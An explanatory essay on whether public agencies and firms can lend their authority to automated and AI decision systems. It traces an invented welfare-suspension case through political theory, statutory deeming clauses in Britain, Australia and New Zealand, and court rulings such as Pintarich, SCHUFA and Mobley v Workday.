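# Borrowed Legitimacy When States and Firms Delegate Decisions to AI

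## What does it mean to say that an AI system borrows authority?

Borrowed legitimacy is the right, or the appearance of a right, that a machine's output has only because of the institution that issues it. The term applies wherever an organisation with power over people acts on the output of a decision system. A decision system is software, from fixed rules to machine learning and language models, whose output settles or shapes a decision about a person. Welfare agencies use such systems to check claims, police forces to pick out suspects, and banks to grant or refuse credit. Lawyers, political philosophers and social scientists study the arrangement, but they use "authority" and "legitimacy" in different senses, which causes much confusion.

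An invented case helps to keep the senses apart. Ruth Keller receives housing benefit. Her welfare agency uses a decision system, bought from a software company, to compare benefit claims with tax and bank records. One night the system finds deposits that do not match her declared income and proposes to suspend her payments. In the morning a clerk opens the file, reads a risk score and a one-line reason, and clicks "approve". The click is a sign-off, meaning a person's formal approval of a machine's proposed decision before it takes effect. Two days later Keller gets a letter in the agency's name, with no reference to software. Her payments have stopped, and she has thirty days to appeal.

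### Power, authority and legitimacy

*Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (Lazar 2022) defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they cannot do the same in return. The agency has power over Keller because it can stop her rent money and she can do nothing comparable to the agency, but a thief who emptied her bank account would also have power over her.

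The agency also has de facto authority, the power to have its decisions generally followed, whether or not it has a right to that power. The payments office stops the transfer without asking why, and Keller starts looking for her payslips. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) sets out the common view that people generally obey a de facto authority because many of them, or some important group such as its officials, think it has the right to rule. According to an earlier version of the entry, Thomas Hobbes and the legal theorist John Austin did not require this belief; for them it was enough to keep order and secure obedience by threatening sanctions.

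The remark about officials matters for software because Keller, who has never heard of the decision system, cannot defer to it, but the clerk can. If the agency's clerks routinely follow the system's proposals, it has de facto authority inside the office even though nobody outside knows it exists.

Legitimacy is the right to exercise power over others, which is different from being good at it. (Lazar calls this right "authority" and reserves "legitimacy" for power that stays within its proper limits.) Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, illustrate the difference with a gifted investor whose friend is careless with money. The investor would manage the friend's savings better than the friend does, but that gives the investor no right to manage them. Likewise, detecting undeclared income better than any clerk does not give a system the right to suspend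 Keller's benefit. This is open to dispute, since some philosophers base the right to rule on good results.

Perceived legitimacy is the belief, among the people affected, that a decision-maker has the right to decide. Surveys and experiments can measure this belief. The sociologist Max Weber made it the foundation of every system of authority, and many social scientists since have simply called it "legitimacy", as Abiri (2026) does in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) records an objection from the political theorist David Beetham that a power relationship is legitimate because it can be justified in terms of people's beliefs, not because people believe it is legitimate.

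Most theorists hold, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, that a legitimate authority's directives give people a reason to act because of who issued them, whatever they contain. If a stranger handed Keller a printout with the same risk score, she would have no reason to do anything. When the agency puts its name to the software's finding, it gives her a reason to respond before she knows whether the finding is correct.

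*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) calls the legitimacy of AI "entirely derivative, borrowed" from the people and institutions that design, deploy and rely on it. They also lose legitimacy when the system fails. In 2020, the UK government used an algorithm to assign school-leaving grades, and it marked down pupils from disadvantaged schools. The public turned on the government, which went back to teachers' assessments. But "entirely" may be too strong, because *The Digital Gorilla* also traces part of AI's standing to its seeming objective, efficient and neutral, which are beliefs about computers more than about agencies. It seems safer to say that a machine can only borrow the right to decide, but that some of people's trust in its output may be trust in the machine itself.

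### The chain behind an agency's letter

In a parliamentary democracy, the agency's own right to decide about Keller is usually explained as the result of a series of delegations, in which each recipient of power must account to whoever delegated it. *Delegation and Accountability in Parliamentary Democracies* (Strøm 2000) analyses parliamentary government in these terms, and a later book with the same title compares all 17 West European cases across four steps: voters to representatives, parliament to prime minister and cabinet, cabinet to individual ministers, and ministers to civil servants. In Keller's case, voters elected the parliament that passed the benefits act and can bring down the government, a minister answers to parliament for the agency, and the clerk works under that minister. The decision system adds a fifth step, from civil servant to software.

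German constitutional law defines this chain in unusual detail. It requires an unbroken link from the people to whoever exercises public power. Becker explains in *The Principle of Democracy* that this link has two parts. A statute must confer the power, and the person who uses it must be appointed by someone closer to parliament, in a line that leads up to a minister who answers to parliament directly. A detailed statute can make up for a long line of appointments, but neither part can wholly replace the other. The requirement also covers internal acts that prepare a binding decision.

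Becker was writing about the boards of two water associations, for which the Federal Constitutional Court accepted a looser standard, and did not consider software. Applied to Keller's case, the doctrine imposes some requirements. Parliament can pass a statute that permits automated checks, but nobody appoints a program to an office, so the clerk has to supply the personal strand. Because preparatory acts count, the proposal on the clerk's screen needs a democratic basis even before anyone clicks.

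Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026) argue in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* that the chain of authority must end in a person, because accountability requires someone who bears responsibility and whom others can punish, remove or overrule. They leave open whether people judge better than machines. An agency can make a system answerable in a sense by logging its outputs, inspecting its logic and auditing its performance, but none of this supplies a responsible person, and neither does a second program that checks the first. Engin and colleagues expect the problem to worsen with agentic systems, which plan and carry out whole sequences of steps, because designers, buyers, operators and overseers can each say that one of the others is responsible.

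Someone at the company that sold the software chose how large a mismatch in Keller's bank records should trigger a proposed suspension. That is a choice about welfare policy, made without authority from voters. Stone and Mittelstadt argue that outside suppliers often make such choices without having gone through any of the steps that authorise the agency. Their example is COMPAS, a tool from the American company Northpointe that scores defendants for courts deciding on detention before trial. Lazar points out that Northpointe's chief executive could influence bail decisions in dozens of jurisdictions by telling engineers to prefer one definition of fairness over another, which no individual could previously do outside the legislative and judicial process.

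### The chain behind a firm's decision

Suppose the same company sells a version of its system to Keller's bank, and the bank cancels her overdraft. There is a chain of authorisation here too, in which shareholders elect a board, the board appoints managers, and the managers deploy the software. But the chain starts with the owners, and Keller is not one of them. The bank can refuse to lend because the money is its own, and it can withdraw the overdraft because she signed a contract that allows it. Engin and colleagues make this point about online platforms, which hold power over their users but offer them no membership, mandate or representation in return, "only a contract".

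The state is still indirectly involved, since it writes and enforces property and contract law. Stone and Mittelstadt assume that a company needs no new authorisation to hire, fire or set loan terms under laws that a national government has legitimated. They ask for new authorisation only where software brings in a new party or changes the power an existing one holds.

In a preface to Cetty's *Understanding the claims about labor markets in debates on 'Private Government'*, the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues that most American workers never negotiate their terms, because the state has already set the default terms of the employment contract in the employer's favour. Anderson calls the result "private government", meaning rule that is not accountable to the people under it. Critics reply that unhappy workers can quit. Cetty answers that many such replies assume full employment, which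 the economy rarely reaches.

This dispute is about how freely the worker or customer consents. Neither side holds that the firm exercises public authority. A firm also cannot acquire public authority by copying public procedure. Abiri discusses Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, and concludes that such arrangements can improve how a platform uses its power but do not justify its having that power.

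Keller has no other welfare agency to go to, and her vote influences this one only very faintly. She can look for another bank, though she has no vote at the one she uses now. Looking elsewhere helps her less if every bank uses a similar system, which is one reason Stone and Mittelstadt doubt that consent can justify high-stakes automated decisions.

### How an institution's standing reaches the output

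The agency's standing may carry over to the machine's output by law, by belief or by moral right. It carries over by law when a legal rule gives the output effect as the agency's decision, either through the clerk's sign-off or through a deeming clause, which treats a computer's output as an official's decision. It carries over by belief when people treat the output like any other agency decision. It carries over by moral right when whatever justifies the agency in deciding about Keller also justifies it in using the machine to decide. People tend to treat these as the same thing because in a well-run office all three hold at once.

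A decision can be legally valid and still lack legitimacy. Parliament might enact a clause deeming every automated suspension valid and leaving claimants no way to question the rule behind it. Keller's suspension would then be lawful, but her neighbours might well find it outrageous, with some justification. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) shows how a decision can be safe and still lack standing, using almost the same example of a system that classifies benefit claims correctly while the people affected have no meaningful way to challenge the rule.

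Suppose instead that the benefits act requires an official to consider each suspension personally, and that the clerk approved Keller's along with two hundred others without opening the files. A court might well strike the decision down. But Keller sees the letterhead, assumes that someone has looked into her case, borrows money from her sister and never appeals. She accepts the suspension only because she believes it was properly decided, when it was not. Stone and Mittelstadt warn of a "veneer of legitimacy" in such situations and give reasons to expect it with automated systems in particular. People seldom re-examine institutions they deal with every day, computed results look objective, and suppliers often keep the workings secret.

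Moral right can also exist without the other two, although examples are harder to find. An agency might publish its rules, consult claimants and offer a quick appeal to a person, and still lose in court because the minister issued the regulation under the wrong section of the act. Claimants might also distrust it because of a scandal somewhere else. But Lazar argues that moral right depends partly on what people can find out. Lazar imagines a town that lets a computer pick a hundred litter constables at random, in secret and without keeping a record. The next day one of them orders a passer-by to pick up some rubbish. The town meant to appoint these constables, but nobody can check that it appointed this one, and Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give them authority. The test is whether a reasonably competent citizen could find out who has the right to decide, so an authority can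 pass it even if citizens don't believe in that authority.

### Degrees of delegation

How much standing the output needs depends on how much of the decision the agency has handed over. Abiri lists what AI systems already do to people: rank, filter, triage, recommend, flag and withhold. For Keller's agency, it is enough to distinguish five arrangements. Officials and vendors often call several of them "human in the loop", but the phrase means something different in each.

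| Degree | In Keller's agency | What "human in the loop" means |
|---|---|---|
| Informs | The software shows the clerk the unexplained deposits and proposes nothing | The clerk makes the decision, with the software's finding as one piece of evidence |
| Ranks | The software sorts 10,000 claims by risk, and clerks investigate the top 200 | A clerk decides each case near the top, and nobody looks at the rest |
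| Recommends | The software proposes suspension, and nothing happens until a clerk approves | Sign-off |
| Decides unless stopped | The suspension takes effect after 48 hours unless a clerk blocks it | Someone could step in, and silence counts as approval |
| Decides alone | The software suspends the payment and sends the letter | At most, people set the rules beforehand and hear appeals afterwards |

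Ranking probably deserves more attention than it gets, though it looks mild. A clerk will investigate Keller if she is number 150 on the list, but nobody will if she is number 250. The clerk may then judge her file very carefully, but the order of the list has already determined that she, rather than somebody else, is investigated. She receives no letter explaining this and has nothing to appeal against.

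The same software may be used to recommend decisions or to make them unless someone stops it. The two arrangements differ in who has to act. If the clerk is off sick, Keller keeps her money when the software only recommends, but loses it when the software decides unless stopped.

An agency can also run several arrangements at once, for instance by letting the software renew simple claims alone but only recommend suspensions. Engin and colleagues object to rules that require only a human in the loop, because such rules treat a person's formal presence as proof of accountability. The table has the same weakness, since it sorts arrangements by their design. If the clerk who approved Keller's suspension had ninety seconds for the file and no access to her bank records, the software in practice decided alone, even though the agency's flow chart would still show a recommendation and a sign-off.

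## How does a machine's output become the decision of an official or a firm?

Statutes usually give a power to a named office-holder. A benefits act may let "the Secretary" suspend a payment, and the Secretary's staff then do so under delegation. Software has no such delegation, so if Ruth Keller's agency removed the clerk and let the software suspend payments alone, a court might find that nobody with the power to suspend her payments had used it. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), written for Australian departments seeking new legislation, therefore requires express statutory authority wherever a system will make an administrative decision itself. A deeming clause usually provides this authority.

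Firms need no such permission. The question of whose decision it was tends to come up later, when a customer or job applicant wants to hold somebody responsible and the firm and its software supplier blame each other.

### Britain and Australia

Section 2 of the UK's *Social Security Act 1998* lets the decisions of the Secretary of State, the minister in charge, be made either by an officer acting under the minister's authority or by a computer "for whose operation such an officer is responsible". The computer is another way of making the minister's decisions, and the section does not deem a person to have made the computer's decisions. The officer can be responsible for the computer's operation without ever seeing the claim. Where a contractor may make a decision for the minister, the contractor's computer may make it too.

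The section first covered the benefits and child support laws of the 1990s. Parliament has since added seven entries to its list, which now includes universal credit, personal independence payment and the state pension. The section contains no safeguards of its own. The department need not tell claimants that a computer decided, publish a list of automated decisions or test the software. Claimants have the ordinary rights to ask for a revision and to appeal under other parts of the Act.

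Section 6A of Australia's Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 is a true deeming clause. *Automated decision making and administrative law* (2021), a presentation by the law firm HWL Ebsworth, quotes its two parts. The Secretary, the civil servant who heads the department, may arrange for computer programs to be used "under the Secretary's control" for any purpose for which the Secretary may make decisions under social security law. A decision made by the program "is taken to be a decision made by the Secretary". The clause therefore covers every decision the Secretary may make under that law, including those that call for judgment.

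The fiction helps claimants. The Department of Social Services' *Steps in the social security review & appeals system* gives the example of a rate calculator that works out how much a person should receive. Because the result legally counts as the Secretary's decision, the person can have it reviewed like any other, first by an officer who took no part in the original decision, then by a tribunal and in some cases by the courts. But section 6A does not itself require accuracy checks or notice that a program made the decision.

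Australia has been slow to add such duties. A Royal Commission recommended a legal framework in 2023, after the unlawful debt-recovery scheme known as Robodebt. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that the government has now given the Attorney-General the task of developing one. Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026*, a private member's bill introduced in September, would make a framework mandatory for government.

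### New Zealand's general power

New Zealand's clause is the most elaborate of the three. Under section 363A of the *Social Security Act 2018*, a decision by an approved system "must be treated for all purposes as if it were made" by a person legally authorised to make it. The law thus attributes the decision to a notional official, who is unnamed and may know nothing about the case. When Parliament passed the clause and its companion sections in 2023, they covered only certain child support payments, according to the Ministry of Social Development's regulatory impact statement, *Automated decision making in the welfare system*.

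The Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Act 2026 removed most of the limits. 1News' *Govt lauds new law allowing AI to make benefit decisions* (2026) reports that Parliament passed it on 29 May under urgency, a procedure for passing bills quickly. The New Zealand Parliament's page on the bill (2026) records royal assent on 4 June, and the main provisions took effect on 1 July. The ministry can now approve a system to make any decision or exercise any power under any legislation the ministry administers. The *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill* extends this power to social assistance programmes that have no basis in legislation.

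So far the ministry has announced much simpler uses than the law allows. Under a New Zealand Gazette notice of 1 July 2026, a system reviews two benefits for people raising children who are not their own. It continues the payment when the carer confirms online that nothing has changed, and suspends it when the carer does not reply by the deadline. Neither step needs much judgment, although a carer who missed the letter may feel differently about the second. (The notice cites as its authority a subsection that the new Act repealed that same day, presumably a slip.)

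The safeguards are also broader than in Britain or Australia. The ministry must keep a published standard for automated decisions, and since July the standard must cover seven topics, including accuracy, bias and human oversight. The ministry must consult the Privacy Commissioner and the Human Rights Commission about the standard, but it approves the standard itself. It must also announce each automated use, though failing to do so promptly does not by itself invalidate the use. People affected have the same rights of appeal and review as if an official had made the decision.

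Section 363C contains an unusual safeguard: an official may replace a system's decision, but only with one that is more favourable to the person, and is never obliged to do so. The ministry can still reopen entitlement through its separate review powers. By contrast, Australia's *National Health Act 1953* lets the responsible official replace a computer's decision if satisfied that it is incorrect, even if the new decision does not help the person.

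Much of the rest depends on the standard, which the ministry published in the New Zealand Gazette's *Notice Under the Social Security Act 2018* (2026). If someone challenges a decision, a person must review it and must have the power to correct it and to look beyond the automated part. The ministry must tell each affected person who is accountable for the decision and how to challenge it. But the chief executive can approve exceptions to the standard. The standard also lets the ministry automate decisions that require judgment, if someone has identified the legal risks and the manager accountable for the process has removed, reduced or accepted them.

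The government's case rests on the volume of decisions, which Louise Upston, the minister for social development, put at millions a year in the National Party's *Improving welfare system efficiency*. She argued that many of them are straightforward and that the legislation has not kept up. In its disclosure statement on the bill, the Ministry of Social Development (2026) adds that automation would free staff for work such as talking to clients about jobs. It expects the wider package, which includes an earlier Act, to save NZ$158 million over five years. Only one policy in this bill saves money, about NZ$20.5 million, by changing what happens when a beneficiary's child turns 18. The argument for the general power to automate is therefore mainly about staff time and accuracy. The ministry has also said that the changes do not involve generative AI such as ChatGPT. That describes its plans,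 but the standard's definition of what the ministry may automate includes patterns found by machine learning.

The Privacy Commissioner's office supported the stronger safeguards but, according to the ministry, "remains concerned" about a general authorising provision. Commenting on an earlier bill, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner (2025) had also asked for a review of the ministry's standard before any expansion. The ministry updated the standard in May 2026, three weeks before the final vote. The government's advisory committee on legislation also warned the ministry about the risks of a broad enabling provision. RNZ (2025) reported, in its coverage of the earlier bill, that the New Zealand Law Society objected to automating welfare sanctions that involve "some form of evaluative judgement". Blueprint for Free Speech's *Digital welfare dystopia reloading in New Zealand with new robo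 law* reports critics' view that the Act should have listed what the ministry may and may not automate.

In the disclosure form, the ministry answered no when asked whether the bill creates or amends a power to make decisions that could significantly affect people's rights or interests. Elsewhere in the form, it explains that automated reviews could lead to people's payments being "increased, decreased, or stopped". The two statements are consistent if the software's decision is treated as an official's, as it is under a deeming clause. Officials already had the power to stop a payment, and the bill only changes what may exercise it. This is a fair reading of the law, but it leaves out much of what worried the critics, who saw that software can use an existing power far more often and without an official looking at the case.

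### A letter that nobody decided to send

The Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) concerned a letter that no deeming clause covered. In November 2014 the Australian Taxation Office told Joseph Pintarich, who had filed four years of tax returns late, that he owed about A$1.16 million, roughly $821,000 in tax and $335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the office to waive the interest. The request went to Ian Celantano, an officer who had the legal authority to grant it but wrongly believed he could waive no more than $75,000.

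The two men spoke by phone in early December. Pintarich remembered Celantano saying that if he paid by February it would "all be over and done with". He also remembered asking Celantano to put that in writing for the bank. Celantano's note of the call recorded a narrower arrangement, in which Pintarich would pay the tax while the office considered the interest.

Celantano then typed some details into a computer template for bulk letters. The system generated a letter dated 8 December in the name of a Deputy Commissioner, and it went out without Celantano reading it. The letter said that $839,115.43 would be accepted if paid by 30 January 2015, and that this "payout figure" included interest. Celantano could not later explain how the sentence about interest had got into the letter. Relying on the letter, Pintarich's bank lent him the money, and he paid the whole sum on the due date.

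In May 2015 the tax office refused to waive most of the interest and demanded another $344,604.90. It later wrote that the December letter had gone out in error, and in 2016 it agreed to waive part of the debt. Pintarich argued in court that in December 2014 the office had already used its power to waive the interest and could not use it again.

All three appeal judges agreed with Pintarich that the letter, read naturally, offered to accept the lump sum in full settlement of tax and interest. But Justices Moshinsky and Derrington held that a decision to waive interest requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act that expresses it. They took this test from an earlier case about a refugee tribunal, where nobody doubted that the tribunal member had reached a conclusion and the dispute was about when it became final. Celantano had reached a conclusion about the payment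 date but not about the interest, and no other official had considered the request. There was therefore no decision to waive the interest, despite what the letter said, and Pintarich lost.

Justice Kerr dissented. He accepted that decisions usually involve a mental process but thought that this "may be rapidly becoming an artefact of the past", since departments already used automated systems to make decisions in bulk. He would have asked whether the officer's conduct fell within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand the outward act as a decision. That test excludes absurd cases, such as a dog catcher who issues a tax demand, but Celantano was doing his ordinary job, with full authority, on a request the office had given him. For Kerr, it made no difference that a computer had produced the wrong words, just as it would have made no difference if Celantano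 had dictated a letter, had it come back with a typing error and signed it unread.

The majority's test let the agency disown its letter because half of the test depends on facts that only the agency knows. A taxpayer reading a letter cannot tell whether the officer behind it reached the conclusion it states. Here the evidence was Celantano's testimony, supported by his notes and later conduct. The majority admitted that the result might seem unfair and might leave people unable to rely on official letters, but thought this was "unlikely to arise very often". Kerr doubted this, as did Huggins (2018) in *Automated Processes and Administrative Law*, who pointed to a journalist's list of 29 provisions, from 11 federal agencies, that already allowed computers to make decisions.

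Pintarich might have won on other grounds. During the appeal he asked to argue that the letter was a binding contract, or that the office could not go back on a promise he had relied on. The judges refused, without ruling that the arguments were wrong, because he had not raised them at the trial, where the office might have called different evidence. In October 2018 the High Court declined to hear a further appeal. Huggins writes that a senior tax official then told senators that the office would take steps to make its computer-generated letters reliable.

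The case is narrower than its reputation might suggest, because the software only filled in a form letter and did not assess Pintarich's request. The majority also accepted that their general account of a decision might not suit every legal issue. A clause like section 6A might not have helped him either, because a court could find that the program had printed a letter without deciding anything. A New Zealand-style rule against unfavourable replacements would have fitted his problem better, but it also applies only to decisions that a system has made.

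The mental-process test can also help people contest unfavourable outcomes. Pintarich could not keep a favourable letter because the court found no decision behind it. Keller could use the same reasoning against an unfavourable letter and argue that nobody had ever suspended her benefit, if no clause covered her agency's software and no official had considered her case.

### When the score is the decision

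SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, sells lenders a score that estimates how likely a person is to repay. A lender turned down a loan applicant, called OQ in the court papers, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. OQ asked the bureau what data it held and how it had arrived at the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the weight of each factor as a trade secret. It also said that it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions. The regional data protection authority took no action, so OQ sued, and the administrative court in Wiesbaden referred the matter to the Court of Justice of the European Union.

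The dispute was over whether Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation applied to SCHUFA's calculation. The article protects people against decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. Such decisions are lawful only in certain circumstances, such as with explicit consent, and people then usually have the right to human intervention and to contest the result. If the bank alone had decided, SCHUFA's calculation was only preparation and the article did not cover it.

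In December 2023 the Court of Justice held that calculating the score was itself a decision where the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court relied on the Wiesbaden judges' finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". Its main reason was that counting only the bank as the decider would leave a gap in protection. An applicant could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, and the bank would have to explain but generally did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

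This is close to the reverse of *Pintarich*, where the Australian majority held that there was no decision because no official had reached a conclusion in their own mind. The European court located the decision in the step that settled the outcome, even though another company would formally refuse the loan.

Under the ruling, whether SCHUFA makes a decision depends partly on how its customers use the score. SCHUFA responded that most of them considered the score important but not usually decisive on its own. If that is true of a particular bank, the score it receives may fall outside Article 22, while the same score sent to a bank that treats it as decisive falls within it. Applicants usually cannot tell how heavily the bank that rejected them relied on the score.

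In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled on what an explanation of an automated decision must contain, in a case from Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that the customer was entitled to an understandable account of how Dun & Bradstreet had used her personal data to reach the result, and that a complex formula would not be enough. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which then weighs the two interests. The judgment makes the *SCHUFA* ruling more useful, because knowing who made a decision helps little if they can explain it with an algorithm that no outsider can follow.

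Later in 2025 Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company €492,000. The company had automatically rejected credit card applications from people with good credit standing, and had not properly explained why when they asked. The *SCHUFA* judgment had extended responsibility to the credit scorer, but a lender that automates its own refusals remains responsible for them.

In 2026, SCHUFA introduced a new score that runs from 100 to 999 points and uses twelve published criteria. People can see how each criterion contributes to their score, which should make it easier to find a mistake or understand a poor rating. Whether the *SCHUFA* ruling applies depends on how heavily a bank relies on the score, which the reform does not change.

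### The vendor as the employer's agent

American courts face a similar problem in employment law. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that used recruitment software from Workday, and all of them turned him down. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In 2023 he sued Workday, not the employers, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday replied that its customers controlled the hiring process and made the decisions.

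Federal discrimination law applies to employers, employment agencies and employers' agents. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in northern California, rejected the claim that Workday was an employment agency, since it did not find workers for employers. But she allowed Mobley to argue that Workday was the employers' agent. He alleged that employers had handed it a traditional part of their own work, rejecting some applicants and moving others forward. Lin distinguished Workday's software from a spreadsheet that an employer uses to sort applicants by its own criteria, because Mobley had plausibly alleged that the software took part in the decision by recommending some applicants and rejecting others. She also saw no reason to treat software differently from a person doing the same job, since that would let employers escape the law by automating.

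In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action, open to applicants aged 40 and over who had also been rejected since September 2020. Workday had told the court that its software was involved in 1.1 billion rejections in that period. Both rulings are preliminary. In the first, the court assumed that Mobley's allegations were true, and the second concerned who could join the case. Neither ruling found that the tools discriminate, and whether Workday acted as an agent still depends on evidence of how employers used them.

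The courts in *Mobley* and *SCHUFA* both looked beyond the company that formally rejects the applicant, but they used different tests. In *SCHUFA*, the European court asked how strongly a lender relies on the score, while in *Mobley*, Judge Lin asked what task the employer had delegated to the vendor. Under her approach, a vendor whose software rejects applicants by its own methods could be an agent of the employer, but one whose software only applies the employer's stated rule, such as requiring a nursing licence, probably would not be.

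### What the affected person can contest

Each rule gives the affected person a different opponent and a different argument.

| Rule | Whom the person can challenge | Main advantage | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deeming clause | The agency, as if an official had decided | The usual reviews and appeals | It is harder to object that no official considered the case |
| Mental process required | The agency | An unfavourable output may have no legal force | The agency may disown a favourable output, and holds most of the evidence |
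| Score treated as a decision | The scorer, and the lender for its own decision | An explanation from the company that knows the method | The lender must rely strongly on the score |
| Vendor treated as agent | The vendor as well as the employer | One case can cover many employers | The person must still prove discrimination |

If Keller appeals, a deeming clause is probably better for her than silence in the law. She doesn't have to prove who decided, and can go straight to showing that the deposits in her account were a loan from her sister. But she loses an objection that might have stopped the suspension without any argument about the deposits. The clause may also not be enough if the benefits act allows a suspension only when the Secretary "is satisfied" that a claimant has hidden income. It may make the decision count as the Secretary's, but it is less clear that it also makes the Secretary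 count as satisfied. None of the three clauses expressly covers this, and the question matters most for the evaluative decisions that the Law Society wanted to keep away from machines.

The right to appeal is also less useful if the reviewer sees only the program's answer. A reviewer can check a rate calculator by redoing the sum, but a risk score is harder to check because the reviewer needs to know which facts counted and how much. Borrowers in the EU may now be better placed here than many benefit claimants elsewhere, since a credit scorer that counts as the decision-maker must explain its method in terms they can use.

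The private-law cases can also bring in the company that built the system, whereas the deeming clauses do not. Under any of the three clauses, Keller's appeal would name the minister, the Secretary or the ministry, and the supplier that set the threshold for suspending her would not have to appear.

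## Can legitimacy be passed on to a machine?

A deeming clause makes Keller's suspension legally the agency's decision. It doesn't settle whether the agency's right to decide about her extends to decisions made by software, because a government can have the right to govern without having the right to use any method it likes. Defenders of decision systems tend to argue either that officials still make the decisions, or that a machine that decides better than officials has as good a claim to decide as they do.

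### The machine as an official's tool

American constitutional law lets Congress hand power to an agency only if the statute contains an "intelligible principle" to guide it. Most statutes meet this test easily. For example, Congress told the Federal Trade Commission to act against "unfair or deceptive" practices, and those words were enough. In *Regulating by Robot*, Coglianese and Lehr (2017) asked whether agencies that use machine learning can satisfy this doctrine and the rules on due process, discrimination and transparency.

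Coglianese and Lehr concluded that agencies can lawfully delegate decisions to machine learning. Calo and Citron (2021) disagree, but summarise the argument in *The Automated Administrative State*. Someone has to give a learning system an objective function, the quantity it is built to maximise or minimise, so there is always a guiding principle. An algorithm also has no interests of its own, unlike a private company exercising public power. If officials choose the goal and answer for the results, they have delegated nothing that the law forbids. In a shorter piece for The Regulatory Review, *Adjudicating by Algorithm, Regulating by Robot*, Coglianese and Lehr compare machine learning to "any other machine: useful when deployed appropriately by responsible human officials". They add that an agency can always disclose the basic terms of the objective function, which in their view meets the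 usual standards for giving reasons.

Suppose an official asks the software company for a system that detects overpaid benefits. The official can state that goal, defend it to parliament and change it. But the instruction fits both a system built to find as many overpaid claimants as possible and one built to recover as much money as possible, and the two would pick different people. The goal also doesn't explain individual results. If the agency tells Keller that its system minimises prediction errors, she still doesn't know why it picked her.

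Calo and Citron doubt that an objective function bears "the slightest resemblance" to a principle addressed to officials. They also accuse Coglianese and Lehr of applying a legal test without asking what it is for. Courts developed the test for delegations to people, whose expertise and discretion were the reason for delegating. Cuéllar and Huq's *Artificially Intelligent Regulation* describes officials setting a goal, such as reducing an epidemic as much as possible, while software keeps recalculating how to reach it. This leaves the choice of means, which is much of an agency's work, to the software.

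Language models fit the tool view even less well. Their developers first train them to predict text, and Lazar notes that they then show abilities with no obvious connection to that task. When an official instructs such a model to "identify claims that need review", the developer has already set its objective function for other purposes. The instruction is more like an order to a subordinate, and the official has to find out whether the model follows it as intended. The developer also has its own interests, even if the model has none.

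*Automatic Authorities* (Lazar 2024) suggests when the tool view fails. If software applies rules that people wrote, those people hold the power. A system probably holds power itself if it can substantially affect people, could have done otherwise and is not under anyone's effective control. It need not be conscious or a moral agent. By this test, the tool view seems sound for a narrow system if officials chose its goal and can check and reverse its results. If officials cannot state a system's goals or reasons, they can answer for little more than the decision to use it.

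### Better results as a source of authority

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz, chiefly in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), treated authority as a service to the people under it. Raz argued that a directive normally binds someone if following it would help them act on the reasons they already have better than deciding alone would. A patient has reason to get well and the doctor knows more about drugs, so the patient does better to follow the prescription. The directive also replaces the patient's own weighing of those reasons. A patient who treats the prescription as one opinion among several and adjusts the dose loses much of the benefit.

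Nothing in this account so far refers to votes, appointments or human beings. Suppose the system is right about 95 benefit claims in 100 and the clerk, working alone, about 85. The clerk has reason to pay people what the law entitles them to, and would do so more often by following the system. Since a binding directive replaces the clerk's own judgment, the clerk should follow it even when a file looks wrong, unless the clerk can tell which cases the system gets wrong. On this account, a clerk who approves everything unread would be doing the job properly, which is awkward for anyone who regards sign-off as a safeguard.

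In *Assessing Automated Administration*, Coglianese and Lai make a more cautious comparison. They point out that human administrators' biases and errors are well documented, and they recommend asking whether a proposed tool meets certain preconditions and is likely to outperform existing practice.

Raz's account has further conditions that rule out much of what the simple version seems to allow. Authority varies with the person and the subject. An expert pharmacologist, in Raz's example, may not be bound by the government's view of a drug's safety. Keller is likewise the expert on her own bank account. She knows that the deposits were a loan from her sister, so the system's finding gives her no reason to think otherwise, however accurate the system is on average.

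Directives should also rest on reasons that apply to the people they address. The system might flag Keller because many people on her street have been overpaid. That could be a good predictor, but it has no bearing on what the agency owes her. Raz further limits authority to matters where getting the answer right matters more than deciding for oneself, which probably include the amount of a housing benefit but not whom to marry.

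Raz argued elsewhere that a directive must at least be presented as someone's view of what people ought to do. A risk score of 0.87 becomes such a view only when an official decides that 0.87 is high enough to stop a person's rent money. A language model that writes "suspend this payment" and gives reasons comes closer to meeting Raz's condition, at least in form.

Someone also has to establish that the machine is accurate. Lazar considers a medical version of the performance argument, in which patients reasonably prefer a drug that works to one that doctors can explain. But in medicine, researchers can run trials, and patients usually share their doctors' aims and have good reason to trust them. Many public uses of prediction lack these conditions. If a judge detains a defendant whom software has flagged as likely to be rearrested, nobody can find out what that defendant would have done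 if released. Keller's agency could test its system's accuracy, since investigators can establish whether a payment was correct, but they would have to check a random sample that included claims the system had passed.

The democratic objection would remain even if the accuracy were beyond doubt. Stone and Mittelstadt, who say Raz bases legitimacy on results, use the example of apartheid South Africa. The state had good reason to enforce its law against murder and may have been justified in doing so, but the regime was still illegitimate. Lazar adds that people have reason to overthrow even a wise and kind dictator. On this view, when some people rule others, the two groups become unequal, and only control by the ruled can correct that.

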